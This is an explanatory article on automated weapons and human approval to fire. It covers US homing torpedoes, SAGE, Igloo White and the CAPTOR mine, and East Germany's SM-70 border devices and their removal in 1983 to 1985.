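# Automated weapons in the United States, Germany and South Korea: cancelled programmes and human approval to fire

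## What an automated weapon decides and where a person can approve it

An automated weapon performs one or more of the later steps of an attack, such as choosing a target or firing on it, without a person acting at that step. The term covers old and simple devices as well as new ones, including torpedoes that steer towards the noise of a submarine and guns that shoot down missiles under the control of a radar and a computer. The United States first used a homing torpedo in combat in 1943. East Germany mounted automatic firing devices on its border fence from 1970, and South Korean sentry guns followed in the 2000s. Governments kept some automated weapons for decades and dropped others before any unit received them. Much of the argument about these weapons is about whether a person has to approve an attack, can stop it, or only switches the weapon on.

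### The engagement sequence

An attack comes at the end of a series of steps that military writers call the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the "kill chain". An imaginary gun that guards an air base, with a radar and a computer to control it, can illustrate these steps.

When a missile approaches a base, the radar detects it as an echo that stands out from the background. At that point the system has only the object's position. The computer then tracks the object by linking successive echoes into a path, which gives its speed and heading. Next, the computer identifies the object by comparing the track with stored descriptions of missiles, friendly aircraft and airliners. Software that does this is called automatic target recognition. The computer then selects this track, out of everything on the screen, as the one to attack. Finally, the gun aims and fires.

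Misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, according to an analysis cited in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021). People made most of those errors. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, sees this as a reason to have machines do more of the identification.

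An automated gun that fires on weak evidence will sometimes fire at an airliner, while one that needs strong evidence will let some missiles through. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that no system, human or computer, can remove both risks, and that commanders have to set the balance beforehand because operators under time pressure cannot do it consistently. If so, whoever set the evidence threshold, perhaps years earlier, made much of the decision to fire on a doubtful track.

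### Semi-autonomous, autonomous and supervised weapons

A person can perform any of these steps or leave it to the machine. The US Department of Defense's policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines its categories of weapon only by whether a person or the machine selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The machine may do nearly everything else, including finding and identifying possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering the munition. The gun at the air base is semi-autonomous if an officer marks a track on the screen and the computer does the rest. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention by an operator. A supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its operator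 can step in and end an attack. Under Work's simple test, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target before activating it, and autonomous if the weapon chooses the target after a person activates it.

The definition of an autonomous weapon has changed little since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the newer directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person. Critics are more concerned about the boundaries between the categories.

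One difficulty is deciding what counts as a target that a person has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each submunition finds its own vehicle to attack. The Pentagon counts the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. Work concedes that some readers find this inconsistent with the policy, but answers that the directive expressly allows a person to select a group.

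Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how people use it as well as on how engineers built it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described a homing missile to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot believes that an enemy radar is in a certain place and launches the missile. After some distance the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous, because the pilot was aiming at a particular radar and the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only that one. If a pilot fired the same missile into an area where some radar might appear, it would be much closer to an autonomous weapon.

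The common phrases about a "loop" do not quite match the categories either. CNAS (2015), a Washington research centre, told a United Nations meeting that in semi-autonomous systems a human is "in the loop", meaning that the machine waits for a person before it continues. The radar-hunting missile does not wait, so a weapon can be semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense even if no one can approve or stop the attack in its last minutes.

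A weapon also doesn't always stay in one category. In a 2015 study for the U.S. Army War College, Jeffrey Caton drew the categories as overlapping shapes because parts of one system may run in different modes at different stages of a mission. Sauer's *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021) describes an approach that tries to separate "old" automatic weapons from "new" autonomous ones, but a 2019 Red Cross report, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, found "no clear technical distinction" between the two. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, call autonomy a spectrum and would ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of drawing sharp lines.

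States have also disputed these words in their talks on autonomous weapons, held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the treaty's expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the addition of "identify" among the most disputed questions of a 2025 session. The added condition could exclude some weapons. If an operator had to confirm the identity of every track, but the gun then chose among the tracks and fired by itself, a government could argue that the gun fell outside the new wording.

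The two approaches agree on classes of target. At a 2026 session of the United Nations group, the chair explained that the draft still covers a weapon that picks its own targets from within a category. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the negotiators had agreed by October 2026 on how to characterise these weapons but not yet on a definition.

### Four places for human control

A person can control the gun at the air base by switching it on, limiting where and for how long it may operate, approving each engagement, or vetoing an attack. One weapon may combine several of these controls. Other people will usually have already decided whether to fight and what to attack. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues that human control works best across that whole process.

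A person switches on every automated weapon, and for some weapons this is the last human decision. The operator can take as long to decide as the plan allows and needs no link to the weapon afterwards, but has the difficult task of foreseeing everything that may come within the weapon's reach while it is on. An officer who activates the gun for ten minutes during a raid can check which friendly aircraft are in the air, but if the gun stays on for a month, the officer has to trust that no stray aircraft will resemble a missile.

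Limits on area and duration make that forecast easier. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are linked when the target moves, because the area it could be in grows with time. After half an hour, a ship that can make 30 knots may be anywhere within about 28 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is four times as large and has room for four times as many other ships. The operator needs to know what traffic to expect there, and the weapon needs a reliable clock and position.

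A weapon with such limits can work without a radio link if it aborts its mission when its time runs out. It needs a link to receive new instructions, and Work points out that a data link adds cost and creates new vulnerabilities.

When each engagement needs approval, which is the strict meaning of "human in the loop", a person decides at the end of the sequence, when the most information is available. The gun tracks and identifies the object, proposes an attack and waits. The operator then needs time to judge, a working two-way link, and some evidence apart from the computer's conclusion. An operator who sees only a symbol labelled "hostile" can do little more than agree with it. If the link fails or nobody answers, the gun does not fire. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned vehicles from choosing their own targets if communications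 failed.

Real-time supervision can also require many operators. The submunitions of a CBU-105 bomb attack within seconds of their release, and Work calculates that approving each attack would take 40 operators per bomb. He concludes that a general rule requiring real-time supervision is unrealistic and might lead commanders to return to less precise, unguided weapons. But his example favours his case, since a gun that fires at one track at a time may need only one operator.

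With a veto, or a "human on the loop", the gun fires unless someone stops it, so a broken link or a distracted operator lets an attack go ahead instead of preventing it. The operator has to watch continuously, notice a mistake and get an order to the gun before it shoots. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that in real operations this supervision turns into rubber-stamping because of short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. The time available depends mostly on the target.

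### How much time the operator has

The time before a target arrives is its distance divided by its speed. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, detected by radar 15 kilometres away, arrives in 15,000 ÷ 300 = 50 seconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second from 2 kilometres away arrives in 2,000 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1,333 seconds, or about 22 minutes.

In air defence the operator gets only part of the 50 seconds. Suppose the base uses an interceptor missile instead of a gun, the computer needs 10 seconds to track and identify the attacker, and the defenders want to destroy it at least 3 kilometres away. The attacker reaches that distance after 40 seconds. An interceptor that averages 600 metres a second needs 5 seconds to get there, so it has to launch by second 35. That leaves the operator 25 seconds to decide, from second 10 to second 35. If five missiles arrive together, one operator has 5 seconds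 for each, and if ten arrive, 2.5 seconds.

Approving each engagement can therefore be practical against a single missile but not against a large raid. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* describes the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system as compressing the sequence "into seconds", with supervisors who can override it. Horowitz told Schneider that the operator of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, can turn on an automatic mode when too many missiles are coming in. The main human decision is then whether to switch that mode on. Pentagon policy allows this by exempting supervised autonomous weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people.

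With only 2.5 seconds per shot, an operator has little control through vetoing individual shots. Being able to stop the whole system is more useful, because an operator who learns that friendly aircraft are approaching can take the weapon out of automatic mode before it selects a target. Airliners fly at around 250 metres a second, so the computer cannot identify an approaching object by speed alone.

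The timing is quite different for a sentry gun. If the gun may fire only within 500 metres, a person walking towards it from 2 kilometres away takes almost 17 minutes to reach that limit. In that time an operator can study a camera picture, give a warning over a loudspeaker and telephone a superior, so lack of time does not justify removing human approval here. The operator may still lack information, since a soldier, a farmer and a deserter who wants to surrender can look alike on a camera at night.

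Still, the figure depends on early detection in open ground. Somebody who breaks from cover 200 metres away and runs at 5 metres a second arrives in 40 seconds, less than the time available against the missile. An army may also want automatic fire for reasons unrelated to the speed of an attack, such as a shortage of guards or the fear that an enemy will cut the link.

### How programmes end

Accounts of automated weapons often use "cancelled" for any programme that ended. This hides large differences in how far the weapon progressed and in what a historian can learn from the programme's end.

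A government cancels a programme in development when it stops the work before there is a finished weapon. A rough marker for the start of this stage is "Milestone B" in Pentagon rules, when large programmes enter formal development. It is the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product.

A weapon can also complete development and never reach a unit. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small American loitering munition (an expendable armed aircraft that can search an area before it attacks), passed its tests. According to Work, the Pentagon's leaders did not field it because they feared unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects the commander did not mean to attack. A version of the army's ATACMS missile that was to carry self-guiding anti-tank submunitions never reached the troops either, but Work gives no reason for this.

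A weapon is withdrawn from service after the forces have already had it. The American navy received the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could search for a ship by radar, in the early 1980s. It never used the missile in combat and no longer has it. Withdrawal can be hard to distinguish from cancellation, because under the directive even a prototype counts as fielded once the forces have it available for operations. A test vehicle that is sent to a war zone and then brought home has therefore been in service, even if it was never produced in numbers.

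Conversion means keeping the equipment for another role. An army might remove a robot's gun and use the robot for reconnaissance, or keep a sentry gun but disable its automatic mode. The programme then still appears in the budget, although the army no longer has the automated weapon.

These distinctions affect how much an ended programme proves. Work cites LOCAAS as evidence that the American military will give up promising weapons it judges too risky. LOCAAS supports his claim because he can point to a decision to end it and a reason for that decision. A programme that ran out of money, or a missile retired because of its age, would not support that claim, even though all three might appear on the same list of cancelled weapons.

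## Homing torpedoes, sensor-directed bombing and self-launching mines, 1943 to 1979

Torpedoes that steered towards sound were among the first weapons to complete an attack after a crew released them. An aircraft could force a submarine to dive, but its crew then had to guess where the submarine had gone. Early in 1942, according to the Naval Submarine League, Admiral Louis McKeehan of the US Navy's ordnance bureau secretly asked scientists at Harvard for a homing torpedo. They worked on one design that listened for the submarine's noise and another that sent out sound and listened for the echo. The first design became the Mk 24 "Fido", which aircraft first dropped in combat in May 1943.

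### Acoustic torpedoes and the Bat glide bomb

An aircraft crew judged that a submarine was below and chose where to drop the Fido torpedo. Fido then picked up noise through its hydrophones (underwater microphones), tracked the source and steered into it. Because the crew had selected the target, Work counts Fido as semi-autonomous. But the crew could rarely see the submarine by then, so in practice they selected an area of sea, and the torpedo attacked whatever source of noise it detected there.

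A US Navy study of August 1946, quoted on the web forum Subsim, counted 340 Fidos launched, 204 of them at submarines, and 31 submarines sunk. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Navy’s Use of Torpedoes* credits Fido with about 15 per cent of the enemy submarines sunk from 1943 to the end of the war. Thirty-one is 15 per cent of about 207, but Germany alone lost more submarines than that in 1943, so the percentage probably covers only those sunk by American forces.

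Germany had tried a homing torpedo slightly earlier. In February and March 1943, six U-boats (submarines) carried a slow model called Falke, fired three of the torpedoes and sank a freighter, according to the U-boat command's war diary, *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*. The command wanted the next model, the Zaunkönig ("wren"), to use against the warships that escorted convoys. It expected to have the torpedo in early 1944, but the head of the navy brought the date forward to 1 August 1943 and accepted the risk of shortened tests.

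A U-boat captain chose a ship, aimed a Zaunkönig torpedo to meet it and fired. The torpedo ran straight until it picked up the sound of the ship's propellers, then turned towards whichever side was louder. The captain also set a switch for what the torpedo did if it lost the sound. If fired from ahead of the ship, it circled until it picked up the sound again, and if fired from behind, it returned to its original course. This comes from ibiblio's *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis from the end of the war.

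The Zaunkönig did not identify its target. U-boat command said it could be used against any vessel moving at 10 to 18 knots. That could include the U-boat that had just fired the torpedo, as well as destroyers and freighters.

German crews used distance and depth to protect themselves from their own homing torpedoes. The torpedo did not arm for the first 400 metres, which it covered in about 32 seconds. American analysts, who had a firing table from a scuttled U-boat, put the run before homing at 500 metres. U-boat command kept the distance short so that captains could fire at close targets, but this endangered the boat if it stayed where it was. Captains therefore had to crash-dive after firing or, if they had fired only from the stern, move away at a certain speed. After the first battle, the command asked for a second setting of about 800 metres that would let boats stay on the surface.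 Most shots had been at around 3,000 metres and had not needed the short setting.

The safety rule that made crews dive also kept them from watching the attack, which made their evidence of hits less reliable. In September 1943 U-boats fired 24 Zaunkönigs in a battle around two Atlantic convoys. *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* records 13 certain hits and three probable ones, with 12 destroyers sunk and three more probably sunk. The Allies lost three escorts, and a fourth was damaged. ibiblio attributes at least two of the sinkings and the damage to acoustic torpedoes. Submerged crews had to judge hits by the sound of an explosion, and several Allied ships reported explosions in their wakes from torpedoes that had hit nothing. The German command concluded from this evidence that the new weapon had been "entirely successful".

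The torpedo could not distinguish a ship from other sources of noise, so the Allies used noisemakers much louder than a ship. By the end of 1943 their escorts could tow these about 200 yards behind them. A ship could also slow down, because the torpedo could home on a ship moving at 7 knots from only about a fifth of the distance possible when the ship was moving at 15 knots. But slowing down made the ship an easier target for ordinary torpedoes. In October 1944 the Americans made 20 test runs with captured Zaunkönigs and found that the towed noisemakers gave good protection.

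Analysts counted 51 probable Zaunkönig hits by the end of the war, seven of them on ships that were towing noisemakers. The Zaunkönig sank 44 per cent of the escorts it hit, compared with 84 per cent for other torpedoes. The analysts thought this was probably because many Zaunkönigs struck near the stern, where the propellers are, and the crew could often contain the damage. Germany nevertheless kept using the torpedo until it surrendered.

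The American Bat glide bomb homed by radar instead of sound. Work describes it as the first autonomous, radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb used in combat, in 1945. The crew selected a ship and released the bomb, which steered itself to the target. As with Fido, people identified the target, and if they were wrong about whose ship it was, the bomb would still have steered towards it.

### SAGE

After the war, the American military also automated the systems that directed its weapons. Work traces this to the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers. The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s.

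Radars around the edge of the country sent reports to SAGE's computers, which turned them into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range and able to intercept. This automated tracking and much of the matching of weapons to targets, but an operator still had to order each engagement. Work does not list identification among the computer's tasks.

SAGE could later send updates directly to the "shooters" without a person relaying them, though this did not by itself remove the human order to attack. A fighter pilot, for example, could receive a newer position for a bomber that an operator had already assigned. But an error in the track could also reach the pilot without anyone checking it first.

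Human approval for each engagement was practical because bombers were slow compared with the distances involved. A bomber flying at 250 metres a second needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. The operators struggled to make sense of reports from many radars at once, and the computer helped with that while leaving them time to decide. In 1956 the US Navy began work on a smaller version for its task forces, which had a much shorter distance in which to spot an attack.

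### Igloo White

Igloo White used a similar division of work against targets its operators could not see. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam moved troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, footpaths and rivers that ran partly through Laos under thick jungle. In 1966 Jason, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, developed a plan to find this traffic with sensors. The American military began using the system the following year.

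The Nation's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New* describes the chain:

1. Aircraft dropped most of the sensors into the jungle. Some responded to sound, some to vibration in the ground and some to chemicals, including those in human urine.
2. The sensors could transmit only about 20 miles, so aircraft circled overhead to relay their signals. The military had planned to fly these by remote control, but they performed so badly that they usually needed pilots.
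3. Two IBM mainframe computers at Nakhon Phanom, in Thailand, processed the signals and produced target coordinates. The unit that ran them was called Task Force Alpha.
4. The coordinates went to attack aircraft, whose crews dropped the bombs.

The Nation says that Igloo White eliminated human intervention in "the decision to kill", because computers determined where and when the bombs would fall. It also points out that people planted the sensors, wrote the programs, flew the aircraft and released the bombs. The final step was therefore not automated, since a pilot could refuse to release the bombs. But a pilot would have needed a reason to refuse, and over jungle he had little besides the coordinates to go on.

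The delay between a sensor's signal and the arrival of the bombs was another weakness. A truck moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels more than three kilometres in ten minutes, so even correct coordinates went out of date. According to The Nation, Task Force Alpha sometimes responded by carpet-bombing an area where a single sensor might have gone off. People chose to attack on this very weak evidence, and gave up much of the precision the sensors were supposed to provide.

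The North Vietnamese learned to fool the sensors with recordings of truck engines starting and with buckets of urine. These tricks worked, as the Allied noisemakers had in 1943, because the machine responded to a sign of the target, and the enemy could produce that sign more easily than the target itself. The system also could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a person on foot near a supply route might be either.

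The American claims about trucks destroyed have been disputed, and sensor data were not enough to resolve the dispute. If a sensor picked up engine noise that stopped after an air strike, the bombs might have destroyed a truck, the sensor or a loudspeaker making the noise, or a driver might have switched off the engine. A reliable count required someone to inspect the wreckage. The U-boat crews, whose main evidence was an explosion, had similarly overestimated their sinkings.

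American commanders were enthusiastic all the same. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the army's chief of staff, predicted that computers and data links would locate and track the enemy on future battlefields "almost instantaneously". He expected an army would then need fewer troops to "fix" its opponents. The Nation interprets "fix" as "kill", but in military usage it means to hold an enemy in place.

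Critics used the phrase "automated battlefield" as an accusation. In the spring of 1972 about a hundred students occupied the physics building at Columbia University in New York for several days. They wanted five faculty physicists to cut their ties with Jason because its scientists had helped to design Igloo White. One of the protesters wrote The Nation's article, so it is good evidence of their objections but a less neutral source on how well the system worked.

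The article calls Igloo White "largely an expensive failure" that cost about a billion dollars a year for five years. It does not attribute the shutdown to the protests or give any other reason for it. Five years from 1967 is 1972, when the United States was withdrawing from the war, so Igloo White may have ended mainly because the campaign it served was ending. Its poor results would have been a good reason to cancel it, but they do not establish that it was cancelled for that reason.

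### The CAPTOR mine

The US Navy fielded the CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", in 1979. The navy would anchor the mine to the deep-sea floor and activate it. The mine then used sonar to listen for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected one that it classified as hostile. No person had to order or carry out the individual attack. People chose the site, the type of target and the moment of activation, but the mine selected the particular submarine, which made it autonomous, unlike Fido.

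Work thinks the risk of an unintended engagement was "extremely low", for three reasons. There were no civilian objects deep under the sea. The mine responded only to a particular type of acoustic signature, and not to surface ships. Friendly and allied submarines would know where the minefields were and stay away.

His first reason is strong, because the deep sea is unusually empty and almost anything large that moves through it under power is a military submarine. Igloo White also relied on unattended sensors, but they were placed where civilians lived. East Germany's border devices, in use since 1970, also fired without a further human act, but their expected targets were people on foot. CAPTOR's safety came largely from its location and would not carry over to a similar weapon on land, or to the later American munitions that searched for vehicles.

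Even in a sea with no other traffic, CAPTOR might have attacked a neutral country's submarine. India, for example, operated Soviet-built submarines in 1979. If CAPTOR was set to detect a signature typical of a Soviet design, an Indian boat might have matched it. The US Navy could warn neutral governments about a minefield, but if it did so publicly, the Soviet navy would also learn which waters to avoid.

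The second reason depends on how well the mine could classify what it heard, and Work cites no trials or combat results that would give an error rate. His argument also concerns how the mine selected a target before it released the torpedo. Even if the mine ignored surface ships, the torpedo might still have lost the submarine and turned towards something else. A depth limit on the torpedo could have reduced this danger, but Work does not say whether there was one.

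Friendly submarines had to be told where the minefield was and know their own position accurately. Neither was certain in 1943. *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* records that U-boats near a convoy reported widely varying positions, and that in bad visibility the command could not be sure its boats were 15 miles apart as ordered. Submarines navigated far better by 1979, but an allied captain who was off course or had missed a message would have had no way to identify himself to the mine, whereas a SAGE operator could withhold an order when a friendly aircraft strayed.

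A further problem is that Work's three reasons apply to a war already under way, in which every Soviet submarine is a legitimate target. If the navy activated a minefield during a crisis, or a ceasefire began while the mines were still active, a mine could correctly detect a Soviet submarine and sink it against the wishes of the American government. Work says the mine needed no human oversight after activation, and he mentions no way to switch it off remotely. The argument for CAPTOR is therefore convincing about civilians, but weaker about whether the people who laid the mine would still want the attack when it came.

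## East Germany's automatic firing devices on the border fence, 1970 to 1985

East Germany put an unattended weapon, the SM-70, on the fence along its 1,393-kilometre border with West Germany. Most of the people it was meant to stop were civilians, whereas the US Navy could rely on an empty sea to keep civilians away from its CAPTOR mine. "SM" stands for *Splittermine*, or fragmentation mine, and "70" for the year of the model. *Verwundet geborgen* ("recovered wounded"; Schmole, 2015), a study of people injured at the border, dates the installation from 1971, but other accounts put the first devices on the fence by the end of 1970.

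### A mine fired by a tripwire

The SM-70 was a fragmentation mine set off by wires, and it did not turn or aim. Germans often call it a *Selbstschussanlage*, a "self-firing installation", and a law journal article, *Victors' Justice* (2001), lists "automatically triggered firearms" among the border defences. The Stasi Mediathek's *Anschauungsskizzen zu Aufbau und Funktionsweise der Splittermine SM-70*, from the online archive of the East German secret police (the Stasi), describes a funnel-shaped casing that held explosive and metal fragments. Taut wires ran to a switch, and pulling or cutting one set off the mine. The fragments flew towards the East German side, where someone leaving the country would be, but an army invading from the west would not.

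The SM-70 fired when its wire moved, with no other step in the engagement sequence. It did not track anything and had no stored description of a target, so it could not distinguish between a deer, a border guard and a child. CAPTOR at least had to classify a sound before it released its torpedo. Under Work's test the SM-70 would count as autonomous, because people activated it before it had a target, although "choose" overstates what a switch does.

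The last human decision was to mount and arm the device. Each device endangered only a short stretch of fence, but it could stay live day and night for years. Nobody could veto a shot, because the guards learned of it only when they heard the explosion or saw a signal in their command tower.

East Germany built the SM-70 to deter escapes, not because they happened too fast for a person to judge. About three and a half million people had left the country by August 1961, when the government began to build the Berlin Wall. According to Hertle and Sälter's *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* (2006), the ruling party believed that only the threat of death, and in the last resort killing, would deter enough people to keep the state in existence. It relied mainly on border guards with rifles, but they had to be in range, see the person in time and be willing to shoot to hit. In 1962 Willy Brandt,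 then the mayor of West Berlin, publicly asked the guards to aim wide.

Schmole writes that the border troops installed the SM-70 to make border security more efficient. With a mine on the fence, stopping an escape depended less on a guard's position, aim or willingness to shoot. East Germany still kept its watchtowers and patrols, and Hertle and Sälter cite a military principle that barriers are fully effective only if sentries and gunfire cover them.

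### Where the devices stood and how many there were

East Germany never used the SM-70 at the Berlin Wall. The Stasi archive gives no reason. One possible reason is that West Berliners lived within sight and hearing of the Wall, while much of the inner German border ran through woods and farmland.

Counts of the devices differ widely. A British Army information sheet of July 1984, reproduced in BAOR Locations' *Inner German Border*, gives about 37,200 charges on 385 kilometres of fence in 1983, or about one every ten metres along 28 per cent of the border. Chronik der Mauer, a German online chronicle of the Berlin Wall, gives a total of some 60,000 SM-70s. The British sheet also lists minefields along another 154 kilometres, with roughly 3,000 mines per kilometre.

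A longer stretch of fence explains only part of the difference between 37,200 and 60,000 devices. At the British spacing, 60,000 devices would have needed about 620 kilometres of fence, and the usual figure for the SM-70's full extent is around 440. The British sheet covers a single year, and Western observers had to count from the western side of the fence, although the devices faced east. The higher number may also include replacements for devices that had gone off. Neither source gives its method, so it is safest to treat 37,200 as a Western estimate for 1983 and 60,000 as the best available figure for the whole programme.

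### Deaths and injuries

Official figures combine deaths from the SM-70 with deaths from mines in the ground. Prosecutors in Berlin attributed 33 deaths to the two together, a count that Hertle and Sälter reproduce and Freie Universität Berlin's *Study* (2017) also cites. The SM-70 alone almost certainly killed fewer, because East Germany had been laying mines in the ground since 1961 and they killed people before the SM-70 was introduced. In June 1967, for example, an 81-year-old West German farmer walked into a minefield by mistake and lost both legs. He bled to death over more than three hours, in view of an East German regimental doctor who did not dare to go in.

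Mines of both types injured another 253 people: 152 civilians, mostly people trying to escape, and 101 border soldiers. Some of the soldiers were probably laying or repairing mines at the time, so not all of these injuries can be attributed to the tripwires. But the devices could not distinguish the soldiers who maintained them from anyone else. A later tally by a consortium of three German universities, *Bei Fluchtversuchen starben in der Ostsee und an den Grenzen von Ostblockstaaten* (2023), lists five border soldiers who died in mine accidents.

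The prosecutors counted only deaths they could trace to an act of violence. On the inner German border after August 1961, they attributed 50 deaths to guards, most or all by shooting, and 33 to mines. Guards therefore killed more people than automatic weapons did, even on the border where East Germany used both.

Survivors described the wounds in court in the 1990s. Holger Weck, whom automatic firing devices had nearly killed, testified that he lay at the fence for an hour and a half before anyone took him to hospital. A doctor, Helmut Went, recalled a man who arrived at his clinic in 1981 with sixteen wounds. The pieces of iron in them reminded Went of industrial scrap.

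Schmole found that such delays were partly deliberate. A regulation of March 1977 told border troops to move dead and wounded people to places that the "enemy" could not see. In August 1981, mines near the village of Elend, in the Harz mountains, wounded two 17-year-olds, René Seiptius and Andre Bauer. Soldiers first dragged them into the woods, and Seiptius reached a hospital only two hours after the explosion. Bauer died. Schmole does not say whether these mines were SM-70s, but the same rule applied to people whom the SM-70 hit. The SM-70 fired without human approval, and soldiers and their commanders then decided how soon the victim would see a doctor.

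### Michael Gartenschläger and the official denials

Until 1976 East Germany denied that the SM-70 existed, and people in the West knew little about how it worked. Michael Gartenschläger, a craftsman who had spent ten years in East German prisons before West Germany paid for his release in 1971, wanted to change that. The Stasi Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70* reports that on the night of 27 March 1976, he and his helpers set off an SM-70 from a safe distance as a test, near the village of Wendisch Lieps. Nobody on either side of the border noticed. On 30 March they returned to the same place, and Gartenschläger took a device off the fence and carried it to the West.

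The Stasi learned of the test explosion only some days later, when it heard that a mine was missing nearby, which suggests that nobody was watching the devices closely. By 25 April it had recorded the theft of two SM-70s and drawn up measures to prevent another. The government had installed the SM-70 so that the fence could be guarded without people, but it now sent armed men to protect the devices. When Gartenschläger came back for another on 30 April (1 May in some accounts), a Stasi unit shot him dead.

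East Germany's denials were no longer believable once a captured device was in the West. They had always been hard to sustain, because West Germans in Upper Franconia had watched the border troops install mines along nine kilometres of border. Gartenschläger added proof of how the weapon worked and what it did to a person.

East Germany kept installing the devices after their exposure. They covered about 248 kilometres of the border in 1976, and by 1983 the British Army counted 385 kilometres. The weapon's existence was embarrassing abroad, but it could deter people at home only if they knew about it. Researchers at Freie Universität Berlin found that a Stasi company faked mine explosions on stretches of border that had no mines. Its men set off practice charges and cried for help, and an ambulance then drove to the border and back so that people in the nearby towns would think a mine had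 injured someone.

### The removal, 1983 to 1985

On 5 October 1983 Erich Honecker, the East German leader, announced that his government would dismantle the SM-70s. The last of them had been removed by 31 December 1984.

Removing the mines in the ground took longer. Chronik der Mauer lists them as gone by 1 July 1985 in one entry and the work as finished on 31 July in another, and does not explain the difference. Clearing or checking the last few stretches could have taken the rest of the month, but the later date is the safer one for the end of the whole operation.

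Chronik der Mauer attributes the decision to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's Protocol II covers mines, booby traps and "other devices", and forbids their use "against the civilian population as such or against individual civilians" in attack, in defence or as a reprisal. Use of the SM-70 fits that description almost exactly. The treaty took effect for East Germany on 2 December 1983, two months after Honecker's announcement.

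The timing makes the treaty a plausible reason for the removal but does not prove it. The treaty originally applied to armed conflicts, not to a government's treatment of its own citizens in peacetime, so East German lawyers could have argued that it did not cover the border fence. East Germany also kept some SM-70s on the fence for up to 13 months after the treaty took effect, and some ground mines for longer, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the treaty already made them illegal. East Germany had joined voluntarily, and its leaders may have welcomed a treaty that let them present the removal as respect for international law rather than as a concession to West Germany.

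Another possible explanation is that East Germany removed the devices in return for West German money. East Germany was short of hard currency, and in the summer of 1983 the West German government guaranteed a large bank loan to it. The removal began soon afterwards. On 5 July 1985, as the mine clearance was ending, the two governments agreed to raise East Germany's interest-free overdraft from 600 million to 800 million marks. The timing is consistent with a bargain but does not prove one, because the two governments were improving their relations and might have agreed to the financial help and the removal separately.

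Foreign opinion also mattered. Hertle and Sälter write that the East German leadership knew how badly shootings and deaths at the border looked abroad, particularly during the détente of the 1970s, and tried to conceal them. This was difficult when the devices were in plain view on a fence and one had already reached the West. But seven years passed between Gartenschläger's thefts and Honecker's announcement, so the leadership evidently tolerated the embarrassment for a long time. On the day of the announcement, Honecker and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, exchanged letters that showed how far apart they were on the stationing of American nuclear missiles in West Germany. Removing the SM-70s allowed Honecker to appear conciliatory without giving way on the missiles.

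The SM-70s were a nuisance to the troops who maintained them. Damp damaged the early ones. Birds, deer, wind and snow could disturb the wires, and the troops strung a harmless extra wire for birds to sit on. Every false detonation left a gap in the barrier until someone replaced the mine, a dangerous job. These faults would have made the SM-70 easier to give up, but they had been known for a decade, so they do not explain why the removal came in 1983.

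The treaty best explains the public justification and perhaps the exact date. Money and reputation probably did more to make the leadership want a change, although the evidence for this is mostly timing. None of these explanations requires the leadership to have changed its mind about killing people who tried to leave, and the government kept that policy after it withdrew the devices.

### Signal fences and armed guards

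East Germany replaced the mines with better alarms. Chronik der Mauer describes the new fence, the *Grenz- und Signalzaun II* ("border and signal fence II"), as a steel mesh barrier with signal wires attached. Some wires ran along the top to detect climbers, and 16 more ran down the East German side, with none on the side that faced West Germany.

The fence raised an alarm if somebody broke a wire or touched two wires at once, so a bird on a single wire would presumably not have set it off. A false alarm was also much less serious than before, because it sent troops on patrol instead of causing an explosion.

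The alarm made no sound at the fence and appeared only on a display in the guards' command post. Older signal fences had sounded an alarm on the spot, which gave people a chance to turn back and hide. With the new fence, soldiers could close off the section before the person knew anyone had noticed. This suited the government, which wanted secrecy, because an arrest in the dark attracted less attention than a detonation.

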